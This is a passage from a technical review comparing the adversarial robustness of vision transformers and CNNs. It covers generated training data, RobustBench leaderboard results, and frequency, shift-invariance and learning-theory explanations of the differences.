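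Patch size had a much larger effect. PVTv2 normally uses 4 × 4 patches on these small images. Reducing them to single pixels gave it much of a ResNet's robustness profile, even though it still used attention. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.2% to 46.6%, slightly above every CNN in the study, but its ℓ1 accuracy fell from 46.1% to 24.8% and its worst-case accuracy from 33.5% to 21.1%.

Liu, Tang and colleagues trained the networks with a shared recipe but did not fully control other factors. The networks range from under one million to 56 million parameters, because some collapsed in training when the sizes were equal. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 they used PGD alone, which may have overstated some networks' accuracy more than others'. AutoAugment made adversarially trained transformers converge badly on larger images, so they used standard augmentation for ImageNette. On full ImageNet they compared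 only a ViT and a ResNet, with worst-case accuracies of 24.8% and 20.1%. The ViT led by 4.7 points there, compared with 14.9 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the smaller gap to the larger data set, although the image size and number of classes changed as well.

### Training on generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and for years WideResNets held the records for adversarial robustness on it. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) argued that ViTs had trailed because they lacked data. They trained ViTs on 50 million images from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures.

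Augmentation alters existing photographs, so a cropped or flipped dog is still the same dog, and CutMix can only recombine animals already in the data set. A diffusion model learns the general appearance of each class and can generate a dog that appears in no photograph. This adds variety, but the generated images are still derived from those the model was trained on, and if it generates a poor image, the classifier is trained on that error.

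Wu and colleagues' standard mixture was 80% generated images and 20% real ones. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, the network trains on 100 million images over 2,000 epochs, counting repeats. Each real image appears about 400 times, but each generated image appears fewer than two times on average, so the network can't easily memorise the generated ones.

They trained ViT-B/2, a ViT-B with patches two pixels wide, for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under PGD-40 was 56.9% with only real images, 66.7% when one fifth were generated, 73.8% when nine tenths were, and 73.6% when all were. The 17-point gain probably overstates the benefit of generated images, because training did not stop early and the network trained only on real images had very likely overfitted by the end. Even so, few changes of architecture have affected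 robust accuracy as much.

The next table uses Wu and colleagues' list to compare networks that various groups trained with generated data. RaWideResNet is a WideResNet with Peng and colleagues' architectural changes.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
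| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 1 million | 800 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million (older generator) | 2,000 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 6,000 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
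| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.8% | 74.9% |

At equal data and epochs, ViT-B/2 beats WideResNet-70-16 by 0.6 points. That is close to a tie on 10,000 test images with one run each, but the ViT has a third of the parameters and needs only slightly more than half the computation per image. The recipes differ in optimiser, label smoothing and the weight β in the TRADES loss. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6, the ViT's score fell to 70.7%, the same as the WideResNet's. The optimiser matters less to the CNN, since WideResNet-28-10 scored 67.4% with their optimiser and 67.3% with SGD, whereas ViT-B/2 trained badly with SGD.

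Data and training length changed the scores more than switching between CNNs and ViTs did. The same WideResNet-70-16 gained 4.6 points when trained on half as many images from a better generator. ViT-L/2 gained 2.8 points from training for five times as many epochs. Based on the reported training speeds, this longer ViT-L/2 run took about 16 times as much computing time as the 2,000-epoch ViT-B/2 run and scored 3.6 points higher. No WideResNet was trained on the same images for 10,000 epochs, so it is unknown whether a CNN could match the ViT's 74.9%.

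In Liu, Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which didn't use generated images, the order was reversed, and the ResNet led the ViT by 7 points under AutoAttack. Those networks were also much smaller and trained for 100 epochs, so the lack of generated images is only one possible cause of the reversal. The result still fits Wu and colleagues' view that plain ViTs need more data than CNNs to become robust.

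Further gains may have a ceiling. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which WideResNets improved with model size and synthetic data, but along a trend that levels off near 90%. Part of the remaining error comes from attacked images that no longer clearly show their original class, and people misclassify them too.

### What stands on RobustBench

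RobustBench has tracked progress in this field since 2020, but its tables now lag behind it. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to its code repository, as of August 2025, to 31 March 2025. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, none newer than 2024, and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255. The repository's tables include neither of Wu and colleagues' ViTs, although the larger one would rank first. These are the top five entries on each data set:

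| Rank | ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L (MIMIR) | 59.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |
| 2 | Swin-L (ARES) | 59.56% | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 73.10% |
| 3 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 58.92% | WideResNet-82-8 | 71.59% |
| 4 | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 58.50% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L (ARES) | 58.48% | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |

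The leading CIFAR-10 network was trained for 10,000 epochs on 300 million generated images, while the networks in fourth and fifth place were trained for 2,000 epochs on 50 million. On ImageNet, MIMIR adds pre-training on partly hidden images to adversarial training, and its Swin-L performs as well as the ARES version.

The results for MeanSparse, a modification applied to trained networks to make them more robust, show how much such a ranking depends on the attack. Bunzel reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28% for the modified WideResNet-94-16, which would rank it first. RobustBench lists 73.10%, probably because it shows the best known robust accuracy and accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. By RobustBench's figures, the modified WideResNet-94-16, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are all less robust than their unmodified versions, so the apparent improvement may be an artefact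 of AutoAttack.

### Reading a leaderboard

A leaderboard is good evidence of the robust accuracy that models have reached. If a ConvNeXt-L classifies 58% of images correctly under a strong attack, then attention is not necessary for reaching 58%. But the ranking is weak evidence of why one entry beats another, because the entries differ in training recipe, data and compute as well as architecture. RobustBench has four Swin-B entries on ImageNet, with robust accuracies of 38.30%, 51.56%, 55.90% and 56.16%. That 18-point range is more than 50 times the 0.34-point difference between the ARES versions of Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B on the same leaderboard.

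Selection also distorts the comparison. Researchers tend to submit the networks on which their method worked and to build on whatever already leads. Of the 75 adversarially robust CIFAR-10 models in the repository's main table, only three are transformers, all of them XCiTs from Debenedetti and colleagues. The ImageNet table is balanced, with 14 transformers, 14 CNNs and one model that combines the two.

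If one family of models is tried more often than the other, its best score will tend to be higher even if the two are equally good. Suppose every attempt's score, for either family, were drawn from the same normal distribution. The best of 72 attempts would on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three about 0.8. With a standard deviation of three points, the family with more attempts would lead by nearly five points. Real entries are not independent draws, but this effect still made the long absence of transformers from the top of the CIFAR-10 table weak evidence against them.

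The tables also don't show how much clean accuracy the robust models lose. Bunzel compared each ImageNet entry with an ordinarily trained network of the same or nearest standard architecture and found that the entries' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average.

The highest ImageNet results now come from models outside the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a very large plain ViT on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned web images, and beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reached 71.54% under AutoAttack with generated images and larger models, after dealing with swings in the training loss that had led to overfitting. Plain ViTs trail Swin and ConvNeXt in ARES, so a plain ViT's record is stronger evidence for the benefit of scale than for that architecture.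 Only a matched run could show whether a ConvNeXt would do as well with a billion images, and few groups can afford one.

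## Proposed explanations: frequency, locality and learning theory

After ordinary training, plain ViTs resist tiny perturbations better than most CNNs, but the benchmarks do not show why. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and three results that are hard to explain provide good tests of them. Swin uses attention but behaves like a CNN under attack. The gap between ViTs and CNNs narrows or vanishes after adversarial training. However, ViT-B remains more robust than ConvNeXt-B under norms not used in its training.

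### Filtering an attack by frequency

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves (low frequencies) make up broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves (high frequencies) make up edges and fine texture. Shao and colleagues argue that CNNs rely more on fine patterns that correlate with the label but mean little to people, and that small perturbations easily upset these patterns. To test this, they split finished attacks by frequency:

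1. Run PGD-40 on an image and subtract the original, which leaves only the perturbation.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the perturbation as the strengths of 224 × 224 wave patterns, ordered from coarse to fine.
3. Multiply by a mask M that keeps some strengths and sets the others to zero.
4. Apply the inverse transform (IDCT) and add the result back to the original image.

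$$x^{freq} = x + \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x^{adv}-x)\odot M\big)$$

The low-pass mask keeps the 32 × 32 coarsest patterns, about 2% of the total. The high-pass mask keeps the 192 × 192 finest patterns, about 73%. Neither mask keeps patterns that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other.

| Network | Low frequencies, ε = 0.001 | Low frequencies, ε = 0.01 | High frequencies, ε = 0.001 | High frequencies, ε = 0.01 |
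|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 55.8% | 66.3% | 33.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 74.9% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 83.1% | 79.0% | 62.9% | 7.3% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 78.0% | 75.8% | 49.6% | 3.1% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 69.4% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 80.3% | 76.4% | 53.1% | 6.8% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 75.0% | 59.0% | 47.7% | 3.3% |

As the budget grows from 0.001 to 0.01, the low-frequency part of the attack lowers the accuracy of both ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d by 16 points. The high-frequency part lowers the ViT's accuracy by 33 points and the ResNet's by 44, leaving the ViT with ten times the ResNet's accuracy. The two hybrids, which put convolution-like layers in front of a transformer, behave like CNNs. ViT-B/16-Res is the more informative hybrid because it had the same pre-training data as the plain ViT-B/16, and its accuracy still fell to 7.3%.

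Benz and colleagues filtered the images instead of the attack and reached a similar conclusion. Removing fine detail lowered the CNNs' accuracy faster than the ViTs', while removing coarse structure lowered the ViTs' accuracy fastest.

The frequency account could also explain why attacks built on ViTs transfer to CNNs better than the reverse. Shao and colleagues suggest that fine, noise-like perturbations exploit quirks of one network, whereas an attack on a ViT has to use patterns that other networks share.

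Their feature visualisations are weaker evidence. They compared the outputs of each network's first block and saw clear edges and lines in the CNNs but hardly any in ViT-B/16. To get maps of equal size, they enlarged the ViT's input to 1792 × 1792 pixels, eight times the usual width. Enlarging a photograph spreads each edge over more pixels, so the ViT's input was much smoother than the CNNs'.

### Finished attacks and new searches

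Shao and colleagues filter the perturbation after PGD has finished, so their test shows which frequencies in an existing perturbation cause the errors. It does not measure how well a network would resist an attacker who searched only for low-frequency perturbations. ConvNeXt-S lost only 4 points when attacked with the low-frequency part, while ViT-L/16 lost 25, but PGD may have put little low-frequency content into its attack on ConvNeXt-S.

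*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) warned against treating adversarial examples as a purely high-frequency problem. Adversarial perturbations against normally trained networks contain more high frequencies than natural images, but removing high frequencies from the input does not make a network robust. The study predicted that an attacker searching the low frequencies would easily find errors there too.

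*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) compared ordinary pixel attacks with attacks on an image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as waves, each with a strength (magnitude) and position (phase). CNNs were more vulnerable to pixel attacks, which mainly add high frequencies, while ViTs were more vulnerable to phase and magnitude attacks, which mainly add low frequencies. These results suggest that ViTs are more robust than CNNs to pixel attacks, but not to small changes in general.

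CNNs may rely on fine detail because their filters are small. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) bases this idea on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, which implies that a filter spanning only a few pixels must respond to a broad band of frequencies. In its experiments, switching to a vision transformer greatly reduced the bias towards high frequencies but did not reduce the overall susceptibility to attack.

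MLP-Mixer's results are also hard to reconcile with the frequency explanation. The model mixes patches across the whole image and has no small filters, yet its high-frequency results are almost the same as ConvNeXt-S's. If sensitivity to high frequencies determined robustness, the two should do about equally well under AutoAttack, but at ε = 0.001 the Mixer kept more than twice ConvNeXt-S's accuracy.

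### Swin, and networks after adversarial training

Shao and colleagues did not run the filtered attack on Swin. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) included a Swin-B in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They removed everything above a chosen frequency from attacked and clean images, then measured accuracy as they raised the cutoff. Their main tests used CIFAR-10 and a PGD attack at 8/255.

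When the images contained only coarse content, the CNNs classified attacked and clean images about equally well, so the coarse part of the attack did little harm. Adding detail first raised accuracy on the attacked images to about 40%, then lowered it to zero as the harmful frequencies returned. The transformers' accuracy on attacked images was already 10 to 20 points lower at low frequencies. Swin-B followed the same pattern as ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B.

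Swin resembles the other transformers in frequency but the CNNs in robustness, which counts against frequency as an explanation of its weakness. The evidence is not conclusive, because Swin's weak AutoAttack results come from ImageNet. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the data set and differ sharply between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that they also depend on the network's frequency preferences.

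Frequency better explains why the gap between ViTs and CNNs shrinks after adversarial training. Chen and colleagues combined the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean one, and vice versa. The damage came from the attack's middle and high frequencies in an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, and from its low and middle frequencies in an adversarially trained one. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) likewise concludes that robust CNNs rely mainly on low-frequency features. Adversarial training may therefore remove the ViT's advantage by making CNNs favor low frequencies, as plain ViTs already do.

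Both of the networks that Chen and colleagues adversarially trained were CNNs, so their results do not show how adversarial training affects ViTs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) partly fills this gap. On ImageNet, PGD perturbations against an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16 had more mid-frequency content than those against an adversarially trained ViT-B/16. Adversarial training therefore changes the ViT's frequency sensitivity too, but the test did not include a CNN, so it is unclear whether the two families end up alike.

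If they do, the frequency account does not explain ViT-B's remaining lead under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ1 attacker can put most of the budget into a few pixels, and a change to a single pixel contains all frequencies equally. Ignoring fine detail might help a network resist such changes, but it should then help an adversarially trained ConvNeXt as much as a ViT.

### Shift invariance

Another proposed explanation is shift invariance, which designers built into CNNs on purpose. A shift-invariant network gives the same answer wherever an object appears in the picture. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) proved in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that this invariance can bring two classes closer together.

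Their theorem concerns linear classifiers, which compute one weighted sum of the d pixels. Suppose the classifier must give every shifted copy of an image the same label, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. It can then separate the classes only by their overall brightness,

$$f_{dc}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i$$

and the margin, the width of the gap between the classes, is the difference between the nearest brightness values. Any weights that favour one position over another make the score vary as the image shifts, which only narrows the gap.

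Suppose one grey image has a single white dot and another has a single black dot, where grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. The margin is 2 without shift invariance and 2/√d with it, where d is the number of pixels. For a 224 × 224 image, the smaller margin is about 0.009, and an attacker can cross it by changing every pixel imperceptibly.

Singla and colleagues extended the result to infinitely wide two-layer convolutional networks trained on two images that are exact opposites. Real CNNs trained on the two dots behaved as the theory predicts. Singla and colleagues also trained identical one-layer networks on handwritten digits, varying only the padding around the image. As padding increased from 0 to 28 pixels, the share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and robustness fell. This is their best evidence for a causal effect, because little else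 differed between the networks.

Whether shift invariance reduces robustness depends on the images. Singla and colleagues measured the average ℓ2 change needed to fool networks on two synthetic data sets, one made from random vectors and the other from pure waves. With 50 random vectors per class, a fully connected network needed a change of 0.113 and a shift-invariant CNN only 0.033. With 50 waves per class, the fully connected network needed 0.129 and the CNN 0.272. A shifted wave is a combination of two waves of the same frequency, so shifting adds no new directions to the data. The theorem about dots therefore does not establish how much invariance reduces robustness on photographs.

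On ImageNet, they compared ViTs with BiTs, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and found the ViTs more robust. They also measured how often each network assigned two shifted copies of an image to the same class. ViT-B/16 did so 83.5% of the time and ViT-B/32 78.1%, against 87.2% and 88.3% for two BiTs. The ViTs were less consistent, as the explanation predicts, but ViT-B/16 was closer to the BiT that scored 87.2% than to ViT-B/32, and four networks are too few to establish a trend.

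### Two stripes

Benz and colleagues illustrated the same idea with a toy task that has two classes, each a single image of a black stripe on grey, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They trained a CNN, a fully connected network and a small ViT, each with just under 5 million parameters, and used two attacks to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that made each model misclassify an image.

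| Network | C&W attack | DDN attack |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | 27.82 | 59.99 |

The attack on the fully connected network added one faint stripe of the opposite orientation in the centre of the image, while the attack on the CNN added such stripes all over the image.

Repeating a pattern can help an attacker. Suppose a network detects stripes anywhere in an image and adds up its responses, each proportional to the stripe's contrast. A hundred stripes at one hundredth of the contrast then produce the same total response as one full-contrast stripe. Their combined ℓ2 size is only a tenth as large, because the ℓ2 norm is based on squared changes, which gives faint changes less weight.

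The toy task shows that shift invariance can let attacks such as C&W and PGD succeed with a small perturbation. It does not show that this explains the gap on ImageNet, because it uses only two images, and Benz and colleagues themselves call the link "vague". The ViT's apparent advantage over the fully connected network is also uncertain. DDN needed a perturbation of 60 to fool the ViT, but C&W found one of 28. Under C&W, the ViT and the fully connected network have similar results, and only the CNN differs clearly.

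Singla and colleagues' theorem also does not apply to the stripes. If the two stripes are the same size, the images have equal overall brightness, and no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate them. The CNN must have used non-linear features, which the theorem does not cover.

The shift-invariance explanation fits MLP-Mixer better than the frequency explanation does. Mixer's patch-mixing weights depend on position, so its patch mixing has no built-in shift invariance. It beat every CNN in Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack test at ε = 0.001. The shift-invariance explanation may also fit Swin, which applies the same attention weights in every window and encodes only relative positions within a window. This should make Swin more tolerant of shifts than a plain ViT, but neither Singla and colleagues nor Benz and colleagues tested it.

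The transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) could be used to test directly whether shift invariance weakens a network against pixel attacks. It was redesigned to be shift-invariant, even for shifts of a fraction of a pixel, and it resisted adversarial shifts better than models of similar size. If shift invariance does weaken a network against pixel attacks, this transformer should do worse than an ordinary one under AutoAttack, which changes an image's pixel values instead of shifting it.

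Results from adversarial training are harder to reconcile with the account. Adversarially trained ConvNeXt is still convolutional, yet it matches or beats plain ViTs of similar size under ℓ∞ attacks. The pattern across norms doesn't fit the account either. In the stripe calculation, spreading the perturbation out cuts its ℓ∞ size a hundredfold and its ℓ2 size tenfold but leaves its ℓ1 size unchanged. CNNs should therefore be at the greatest disadvantage under ℓ∞ attacks, but ConvNeXt-B trailed ViT-B only under ℓ2 and ℓ1. Giving ConvNeXt-T a stem of overlapping convolutions also raised its ℓ2 accuracy by 10 points in Singh and colleagues' tests, although overlapping filters should, if anything, make a network more tolerant of shifts.

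### Benign overfitting in a simplified transformer

The frequency and shift explanations came from experiments on ordinarily trained networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* instead examines when an adversarially trained transformer that fits its training data almost perfectly will still classify new, attacked images correctly. Overfitting is called benign when it does not prevent this.

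The paper proves its results for artificial data. Each image has M patches. One patch contains the signal, which is a fixed vector, μ₊ or μ₋, depending on the class. The others contain random noise orthogonal to both vectors. The attacker can move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. The network has one self-attention layer and a linear output layer, and training adjusts only the attention layer's query, key and value matrices.

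What matters is the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}}$$

where ‖μ‖₂ is the length of the signal, σ_p the noise level and d the number of values in a patch. The proof also assumes that d is very large compared with the number of training images N, that M stays fixed as d grows, and that the starting weights and learning rate are small.

The main theorem covers two ranges of τ:

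- If τ is below roughly ‖μ‖₂ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, and N·SNR² exceeds a constant, the attention learns to favour the signal and training proceeds much as it would without attacks.
- If τ is larger but still below a constant multiple of ‖μ‖₂, the attention weights stay almost equal and the transformer reduces to a linear model. It needs about M times as many training steps, and N·SNR² must be at least of order 1/ϵ, where ϵ is the target training loss.

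In both ranges the loss on attacked training images falls to ϵ, and with high probability the errors on new images satisfy

$$\text{clean error} \le e^{-C d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2}, \qquad \text{robust error} \le e^{-C d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2 (1-\tau/\|\mu\|_2)^2}$$

for some constant C. If the bound on clean error is e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, an attacker with a budget of half the signal's length raises the bound to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. A second theorem gives a limit for every classifier, transformer or not. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖₂, the robust error is at least 25%.

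In experiments on artificial data with up to 22 training images, test accuracy was high or low depending on whether N·SNR² exceeded a roughly constant value, as predicted. Tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with added noise to control the SNR, gave similar results.

These results do not establish whether transformers or CNNs are more robust. The theorem puts an upper limit on the transformer's error, and a CNN with a looser proven limit could still make fewer errors. The experiments included no CNN. The paper does find that the transformer needs far fewer training steps than an earlier proof gives for CNNs, but the two proofs make different assumptions, and the comparison concerns training speed, not final robustness. The data may also suit attention unusually well, since one patch holds the whole signal and attention can learn to single it out.

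The simplified network also lacks a convolutional stem, GELU and a hierarchical layout, the parts that made the largest differences in controlled experiments. Every patch attends to every other, so the theory does not cover Swin's windowed attention. For other norms, the theory converts an attacker's budget into an equivalent ℓ2 budget using a factor that depends on the patch size and not on the architecture, so it does not explain why one family would resist unseen attacks better.

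The second range of τ suggests why the gap might shrink. If adversarial training keeps attention weights nearly equal, a transformer loses what distinguishes it from simpler networks. This would fit Singh and colleagues' finding that ViT-S and a similar network without attention had almost the same ℓ∞ robustness. But the collapse to a linear model can't carry over literally, because a real ViT-B can reach about 75% clean accuracy on ImageNet after adversarial training.

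### Lipschitz bounds and associative memory

A network's Lipschitz constant K measures its worst-case sensitivity:

$$\|f(x)-f(z)\| \le K\,\|x-z\| \quad \text{for all } x, z$$

If each class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most K and the winning score leads by m, no perturbation smaller than m/(2K) can change the predicted class. K alone does not rank networks by robustness, because doubling all the scores doubles both K and m and leaves the decisions unchanged.

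Luo connects this measure to frequency, reporting that high-frequency signals in the data produce larger gradients than low-frequency ones. This could explain how relying on fine detail makes a network fragile. But like the frequency account, it has difficulty explaining Swin, which resembles the other transformers in its frequency behavior but not in its robustness.

Shao and colleagues also mention that attention is mathematically equivalent to a modern Hopfield network, a kind of memory that retrieves stored patterns. Earlier work found that a simple one-layer memory of this type resisted attacks on handwritten digits. The analogy doesn't explain why Swin does poorly despite using attention, or why MLP-Mixer does well without it.

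### Where augmentation fits in

The benign-overfitting theory comes closest to including augmentation in its mathematics. Its condition depends on N·SNR², and adding noisy copies of the training images raises N but lowers the SNR. If an augmentation doubles the number of images and halves the SNR, the product halves and the augmentation does harm. The paper offers this as practical advice, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, because noisy copies of one image are not independent examples. Mixup and CutMix are further from the theory because they put two signals into one image and blend the labels, whereas the theory allows only one signal and one definite label per image.

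*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes research in which adversarial training and augmentation with Gaussian noise both made networks more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. Augmentation can therefore change which frequencies a network is most vulnerable to, as can a change of architecture.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of a fine-tuned ViT-B/16. Despite the title, they trained it on blurred or noisy images rather than worst-case attacks. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely changed accuracy on noisy ones, and training on noise did not help with blur.

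After fine-tuning, the correct class emerged at an earlier layer and the spread of attention changed, more for blur than for noise. Gao and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to break the network's internal activity into separate features, and found that these features responded to corruption almost exactly as they had before fine-tuning. The improvement was therefore specific to the corruption used in training and apparently needed no new set of features. The study included no CNN and no adversarial attack, so it does not bear directly on the ranking.

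No study has tested whether heavy augmentation changes a transformer's frequency preferences on ImageNet, although suitable networks exist. The released versions of ViT-B/16 differ greatly in robustness because they were trained differently, but Shao and colleagues ran their filtered attack on only one of them. Running it on the DeiT and SAM versions would show how much of the preference for low frequencies comes from the architecture and how much from the training.
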